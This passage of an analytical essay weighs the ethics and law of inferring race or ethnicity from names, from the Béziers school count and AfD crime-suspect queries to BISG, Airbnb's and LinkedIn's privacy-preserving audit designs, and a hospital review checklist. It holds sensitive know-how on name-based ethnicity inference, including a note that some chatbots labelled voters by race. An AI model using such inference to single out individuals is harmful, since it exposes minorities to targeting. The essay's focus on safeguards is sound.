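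In practice, researchers have had some freedom to use names. CNIL accepts that analysing first names and surnames can, under certain conditions, reveal discrimination, according to Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques ?*. A paper from a meeting of the French statistical society, SFdS (2009), describes sorting lists of pupils or jobseekers by the ethnic sound of their surnames. According to the paper, even the most scrupulous researchers approved of such work.

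The paper describes this as putting oneself in the discriminator's place. The researcher is estimating perceived race, not how the jobseekers would describe themselves.

For measuring diversity at work, CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025) instead advises employers to prefer anonymous surveys. Workers answer for themselves, and the employer never has a label next to anyone's name. But the employer also can't match the answers to its pay records, so the survey itself has to ask about pay or promotion.

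### Counting Muslim pupils in Béziers

On May 4, 2015, Robert Ménard, the mayor of Béziers in southern France, said on television that 64.6% of pupils in the town's schools were Muslim. He had won office the year before with support from the far-right National Front. The Independent reported that he said the administration had counted the children's names "class by class". Ménard admitted he had no right to do this, but insisted that first names reveal people's religion.

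Parents choose a child's first name, so it is weak evidence of what the child believes. Some children named Mohammed have parents who don't practise any religion, and some children in Muslim families are called Adam or Sarah, so counting names can't support a figure as precise as 64.6%.

Members of parliament protested against the count the next day. Christophe Borgel, a Socialist, told the Assemblée nationale that in a secular republic a name or an origin does not indicate a belief. Cécile Duflot of the Greens said the count imposed an identity on people and that the mayor had boasted of knowing it was illegal, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Fichage des élèves à Béziers*.

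Police searched for a file on May 5 and questioned Ménard. The prosecutor was investigating whether anyone had illegally kept records based on ethnicity, and by early July he had closed the case for lack of proof, according to Le Vif's *France* (2015). The town argued in court that the search had shown there was no file of Muslim pupils, according to a document from the Tribunal administratif de Montpellier.

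The prosecutor's decision did not establish that such a count is lawful. Article 9 covers religion as well as racial or ethnic origin, so under the CJEU's reading, a town that now used software to pick out Muslim-sounding names from its school database would probably be processing special category data, even if it kept only the total.

Ménard announced a single percentage and did not identify any child. But he linked the figure to immigration, and families with Arabic names learned that their mayor saw their children as a problem to be counted. French researchers had sorted pupils' names in a similar way without such an outcry, but they were studying how others treat people and did not announce their results on television as a warning about a town's children.

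### First names of crime suspects in Germany

In Germany, members of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) have similarly asked state governments for the most common first names of German citizens suspected of certain crimes. German police statistics record suspects' citizenship but not their ethnicity, so the party members are using names to look for immigrant backgrounds among suspects with German passports. When the government of Saarland answered a question about knife attacks, the most common names included Michael, Daniel and Andreas.

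Members of German state parliaments generally have a constitutional right to answers from the government, but other people's rights, including privacy, can limit it. A list of common first names identifies nobody on its own, but a rare name could identify a suspect if the answer also gave a small town and a date. A separate EU directive protects sensitive data in police work, including data revealing ethnic origin.

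Such a list can also mislead people about groups. Suppose police have 1,000 suspects. Of these, 900 belong to a majority group and share 300 first names equally, so each name appears three times. The other 100 belong to a minority and share ten other names equally, so each appears ten times. The ten most common names then all belong to the minority, although it makes up only a tenth of the suspects.

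Even a complete list would not show that people with certain names commit more crime. An analyst would also need to know how many people in the population have each name, and how old they are, because young men are more likely than other people to be suspects. A politician can publicise the list without this information, and people who share a name on it may face suspicion.

### The contrast with the United States

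An American bank can use BISG to estimate race where its files don't record it, then check whether Black customers pay more for car loans. Its legal risk lies mainly in how it responds to the results. A bank in Britain or the EU would need an exception to Article 9 before making any estimates, and in France it would also have to consider the 2007 ruling. Without an exception, a European bank could break the law just by making the estimates, even if it treated every customer alike and deleted the results the same day.

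## Is it acceptable even to measure groups this way, and under what safeguards?

Using names to estimate the race or ethnicity of groups can be acceptable if nobody uses the estimates to decide how to treat a person in the dataset, no better data exist, and someone can act on the result. Even then, some people in the dataset will have good reasons to object, and careful design can meet only some of their objections.

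### It overrides what people say about themselves

A woman who has always described herself as Black may appear in a bank's analysis as 83% likely to be White. Nobody tells her, so she can't correct it. Assigning her an identity without asking wrongs her, even if no decision depends on it. Lockhart and colleagues add that the tools misrecognise some groups far more often than others. Gautam and colleagues also raise this concern, and it is personal for three of them, who are trans and have names that popular inference tools probably can't interpret.

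The best reply is that the probability describes people with her surname in her neighbourhood, not her in particular. About 83 of every 100 are White, and she is one of the other 17. If the bank only uses the probabilities to calculate group figures, it never records her as White. Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles for using the tools responsibly instead of calling for a ban. *What's in a Name?*, a blog post about their study, says the tools work better for aggregates than for individuals.

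This reply doesn't help people for whom the tool has no category, such as Arab Americans.

### It treats race as something a name contains

Software that infers from the surname "Washington" that someone is Black can make race look like a natural fact about that person. *Risks to Communities*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible AI, warns that uncritical use of demographic categories can make them seem natural and fixed across places and times. Such use can also present race as an isolated trait, when institutions and relationships shape what race means. For example, if a report finds that Black borrowers pay more interest, readers may look for the cause in the borrowers and overlook how the lender sets its prices.

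People invented racial categories, but they also act on them. A landlord who turns away callers named Washington is using a racial category, and a researcher needs the same category to detect the discrimination. BISG can give the same surname very different racial probabilities in different neighbourhoods, so it doesn't assume that a name alone determines race.

The objection still limits where these methods make sense. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, by LinkedIn employees, describes a system built around the official US categories, which most Americans recognise. The paper expresses doubt that the system would transfer easily to the EU, where migration status, religion, and Roma or African descent matter to different degrees in different countries. Better software won't make the measurement meaningful if the people concerned don't agree on what the groups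 are.

### Nobody agreed to it

People give a bank their name and address to get a loan, not to have the bank estimate their race. Some have deliberately left a question about race blank, and guessing the answer overrides that choice.

Relying on volunteers can give the wrong answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race in its voluntary survey. LinkedIn adjusted the results for differences between members who replied and those who didn't. The adjusted figures showed the direction of a bias correctly, but their estimates of its size were unreliable. The researchers who studied tax audits couldn't have asked the filers of 148 million returns for permission, and the taxpayers facing extra audits had the most to gain from the study.

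These are reasons to measure groups without individual consent in some cases, but not to do it in secret. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a privacy setting that lets LinkedIn members keep their data out of these tests. LinkedIn also leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. Other organisations could exclude anyone who has declined to state their race, although the results would then cover fewer people.

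### It lets institutions avoid asking

Estimating race is easier than persuading people to report it. A hospital that can buy estimates may never improve its forms, and most of the errors will affect its minority patients. The Federation of American Scientists reported in September 2026 that race questions were starting to disappear from federal data collections, for reasons that included paperwork and new legal interpretations. Officials may find it easier to drop these questions if they believe software can estimate the answers.

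Organisations can't always ask people their race or ethnicity. American lenders generally can't ask car buyers about race, and a health department can't survey patients who have died. Asking also leaves the organisation holding accurate answers that could leak. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* points out that checking a system for bias after its launch often means collecting new sensitive data.

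But estimates can't completely replace asking people their race or ethnicity, because BISG's own tables depend on people's census answers. An organisation that is allowed to ask could use estimates only for its old records and set a date after which it will rely on people's own answers.

### It gives better tools to people who want to target individuals

A researcher who improves predictions for Black voters also makes those voters easier to pick out. Pontins and the immigration agents at Motel 6 worked from lists by hand, but software could have checked every booking in the country.

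Defenders of open research reply that people with bad intentions don't need researchers' help. The agents at Motel 6 marked names on guest lists with a pen, and anyone can download the census surname table, so withholding BISG software would mainly hinder auditors.

That argument is good for BISG in the United States but weaker for new tools that infer caste or religious sect, which may let people do something they couldn't do before. It also leaves out scale, because sorting millions of voters by hand would take years.

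### What goes unseen if nobody measures

The US government has limited the personal data its agencies hold for nearly 50 years. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues call this a large-scale experiment in data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the data it needs. It protects privacy, but it can leave agencies without the data on race they need to find out whether their programmes treat groups fairly. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, makes this point in a policy brief on the work.

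Companies have the same problem, and *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) examines how hard it is to obtain demographic data for fairness work. Silence about race isn't necessarily neutral. Lin (2026), a law professor, describes institutions that avoid race selectively, where people receive the material benefits of citizenship.

The tax audits are the clearest example of how a racial gap can stay hidden, because the IRS had no data on race that would have shown it.

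Without measuring groups, Airbnb, the home rental company, could not have known whether a racial gap in bookings was closing. Its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in 2021, guests whom others would perceive as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. By 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. In between, Airbnb had let more guests book without a host's approval and made pending requests more prominent to hosts. There was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much these changes narrowed the gap.

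The case for measuring is much weaker if nobody intends to act on the result. If an organisation won't change its policies whatever it finds, measuring has little benefit to justify the risk to people's privacy.

### Which safeguard answers which objection

| Safeguard | Objection it helps to answer | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a random sample of people their race and check the estimates against their answers | It overrides identity and lets institutions avoid asking | People who don't reply may be different |
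| Keep probabilities instead of labels | It overrides identity and treats race as a fact about a name | A 97% probability is almost a label |
| Keep the analysts separate from the people who make decisions | It helps people target individuals | Managers can change the arrangement later |
| Delete each person's estimate once the group figures are ready | Nobody agreed to it, and someone could use the estimates to target people | Anyone with the names and addresses can make the estimates again |
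| Set a minimum size for any group in the results | Nobody agreed to it, and small groups can expose individuals | Someone can compare overlapping groups |
| Publish the uncertainty | It treats race as a fact about a name | Readers may remember only the headline figure |

Asking a sample of customers their race does the most to improve the estimates. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen customers, each assigned a 70% probability of being Black, state their race, and 550 say they are Black. Chance would seldom move the result more than 3 points from 70%, so the probabilities are too high for this file and the analyst can lower them. The answers can also show whether Black customers with high probabilities fare worse than Black customers with low ones. If they do, regression would overstate a racial gap.

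A minimum group size does not always protect individuals' privacy. Suppose a company reports that its 20 Asian employees earn $40,000 on average. A month later, after one more joins, it reports an average of $41,000 for the 21. If nobody else's pay has changed, a colleague can work out that the newcomer earns $61,000 (21 × 41,000 − 20 × 40,000). The company therefore needs both a minimum group size and a rule against publishing figures for nearly identical groups.

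The choice of method can affect an estimate more than chance does, so publishing a margin of error for chance isn't enough. The tax audit study dealt with this by reporting both a weighted and a regression estimate.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb began this work after Black travellers reported that hosts had turned them away, so it studies perceived race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain that the company considered BISG too inaccurate for the purpose. Instead, people look at each guest's first name and photo. The process is meant to keep Airbnb from learning which race they chose for which guest:

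1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs these counts until at least five guests share each combination, averaging the counts of similar guests and removing very unusual guests. Privacy researchers call this k-anonymity, here with k = 5.
3. It gives each guest a random code, stores the codes with the blurred counts, and discards the link between codes and accounts.
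4. It puts the codes in a second file with first names and photos, and encrypts this file so that only an outside research partner can read it.
5. People at the partner record the race they perceive and send back only the codes and races.
6. Airbnb matches the races to the blurred counts. If all the guests with the same counts have the same perceived race, it changes one at random.
7. It removes the codes, deletes both exchanged files and calculates the gap. The remaining data delete themselves after 30 days.

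Basu and colleagues illustrate the blurring with five guests and groups of two. One guest has 1 acceptance and 1 rejection, and another has 1 acceptance and 2 rejections, so both are assigned the average, 1.5 rejections. Two others already match, with 2 acceptances and 1 rejection each. The fifth has 11 acceptances, which would identify that guest, so Airbnb would drop the record.

Blurring reduces accuracy somewhat. In simulations with groups of at least 5 or 10, the smallest change in the gap that Airbnb could reliably detect grew by up to 20%. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company now checks how much blurring distorts the data by comparing the counts before and after, without using race. In the five-guest example, the remaining guests' acceptance counts are unchanged, but the correlation between their old and new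 rejection counts is only 0.58.

The photos are the weakest point, because an employee of the research partner could match them to pictures elsewhere online and learn who the guests are. Basu and colleagues rated the likelihood of this as high and were looking for ways to disguise faces. A dishonest member of Airbnb's team could do more damage by altering the software to save the link between codes and accounts, which would expose everyone in the file, but Basu and colleagues considered this unlikely. A team member could also match the files before the random changes in step 6. That would reveal a guest's perceived race with certainty only if everyone in the guest's group had the same one, which was true for under 1% of guests in most simulations.

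Even if everyone follows the rules, the design only prevents someone from being certain of a guest's recorded race. If four of the five guests with the same counts are perceived as Black, someone who knows a guest's counts can be 80% sure that the guest is recorded as Black. Basu and colleagues reply that a person who wanted to target a few guests could simply look at their profile photos.

### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

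LinkedIn uses BISG and involves no outside partner. Its testing team has the race estimates, and a product team has the results of the system under test, such as how well it ranked jobs for each member. The encryption is meant to stop either team from seeing both for the same person:

1. The testing team calculates race probabilities from surnames and ZIP codes and adds the survey answers it has. It changes about 5% of those answers at random, then lowers the highest probabilities so that survey answers don't stand out.
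2. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes the originals.
3. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own member IDs and results, both encrypted.
4. The testing team adds its encryption to the product team's IDs. The two layers produce the same code whichever team went first, so it can match the rows without reading any ID. It then deletes the codes.
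5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the results. The results stay encrypted, because this form of encryption allows people to add up numbers they can't read.
6. The product team decrypts only the averages for each group.

Suppose three members have a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of being Black, and the system served only the first one badly. Those chances add up to 1.0, and the badly served member accounts for 0.7, so the weighted failure rate for Black members is 70%. The testing team multiplies both 0.7 and 1.0 by a secret number, such as 13, before handing them over. The product team decrypts 9.1 and 13 and divides them to get 70%, but it can't recover the original totals.

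LinkedIn has used the system on two of its ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial gaps. This is only mildly reassuring, because weighting often understates gaps and LinkedIn's margins of error account for chance but not for the errors in BISG.

The final averages can still leak information, because LinkedIn adds no random noise to them. Suppose a test covers members whose probabilities add up to 200 Black and 600 White people, and the product team repeats it after changing one member's result from 0 to 1. If that member has an 80% chance of being Black and a 10% chance of being White, the Black average rises by 0.4 percentage points (0.8 ÷ 200) and the White average by less than 0.02 (0.1 ÷ 600). A team that knew roughly how large the groups were could work out the member's probabilities from these changes. The random changes in step 1 would make the comparison less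 precise, but LinkedIn relies mainly on rules to prevent such comparisons. Each new test needs approval and a minimum number of records, and teams may not repeat a test with only a few entries changed.

Altering the survey answers also gives only limited protection. About 95% stay the same, so anyone who obtained a member's answer after this step would usually learn the true one. LinkedIn's developers accept that this step would be weak on its own and rely mainly on the encryption and prompt deletion.

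### Who can get the tools

Both systems control only what happens inside one company, so they don't stop someone else from downloading a free BISG package or typing a list of names into a chatbot. The names are often easy to find, too. For *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike gathered the voter rolls of five countries from electoral commissions' websites and online archives.

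A company that runs a language model on its own servers can forbid users to infer a named person's ethnicity, train the model to refuse, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. But refusals have been uneven. Google's and OpenAI's models labelled thousands of American voters by race or ethnicity for Dasanaike, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused some similar requests in tests by Pipal and colleagues.

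Any such rule is hard to enforce well, because an auditor and an abuser can send the same request, with a name, a place and a list of races. The provider can't tell from the request whether the answer will be used to calculate group averages or to compile a list of people to visit. It could block all such requests, which would also prevent the audits, or let researchers apply for access. Neither policy would affect the small open models that run on a home computer.

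Researchers therefore can't do much to keep these tools from people who want them, but they can avoid identifying targets for those people. They can publish their code, accuracy for each group and group results without publishing a label for each named person. They should be more careful with a model trained to recognise a persecuted minority. If other scholars need the individual records to check the work, they could examine them on a secure computer instead of receiving a copy.

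### A checklist worked on one study

Suppose an American hospital wants to know whether its Black patients wait longer than its White patients to see a specialist. It has 40,000 referrals from the past three years, and race is missing from half of them. It plans to buy a BISG label for each of these patients, add the labels to their medical records and publish the gap for every clinic. A review board could ask:

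| Question | The hospital's plan | What the board should require |
|---|---|---|
| Could the result change anything? | It will "review" waiting times | A named manager who can change how the hospital books appointments, and a date for deciding |
| Does the study need self-identified or perceived race? | It doesn't specify | Self-identified race, unless the study is about how staff react to names |
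| Could the hospital ask patients instead? | It won't ask anyone | A question for all new patients, and a survey of 2,000 past patients chosen at random |
| Do patients know, and can they refuse? | No | A public notice, a way to opt out, and no estimates for patients who declined to state their race |
| Could anyone act on a guess about one patient? | Doctors and booking staff would see the labels | Probabilities that only two analysts can see, and deletion once the totals are ready |
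| Are any groups too small? | It will report on every clinic | Results only for clinics with an estimated 50 or more patients in each group |
| How wrong could the answer be? | It will publish one figure | Estimates from weighting and regression, checked against the survey |
| What will the hospital release? | The full file | The code and the group totals |

If the hospital can't change how it books appointments, the board should reject the study at the first question. Otherwise, it could approve the revised plan. Suppose weighting then shows that Black patients wait 4 days longer and regression shows 9 days, while the gap among patients who answered the survey is 7 days. The hospital can't be sure of the exact gap, but it has good reason to look for the cause.

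The hospital's outreach office might then ask for the names of everyone with at least an 80% chance of being Black, so that it can phone them to offer earlier appointments. The board should refuse because, as with the health plan's reminder calls, the list would miss many Black patients, and the office can instead phone everyone who has waited more than 60 days.
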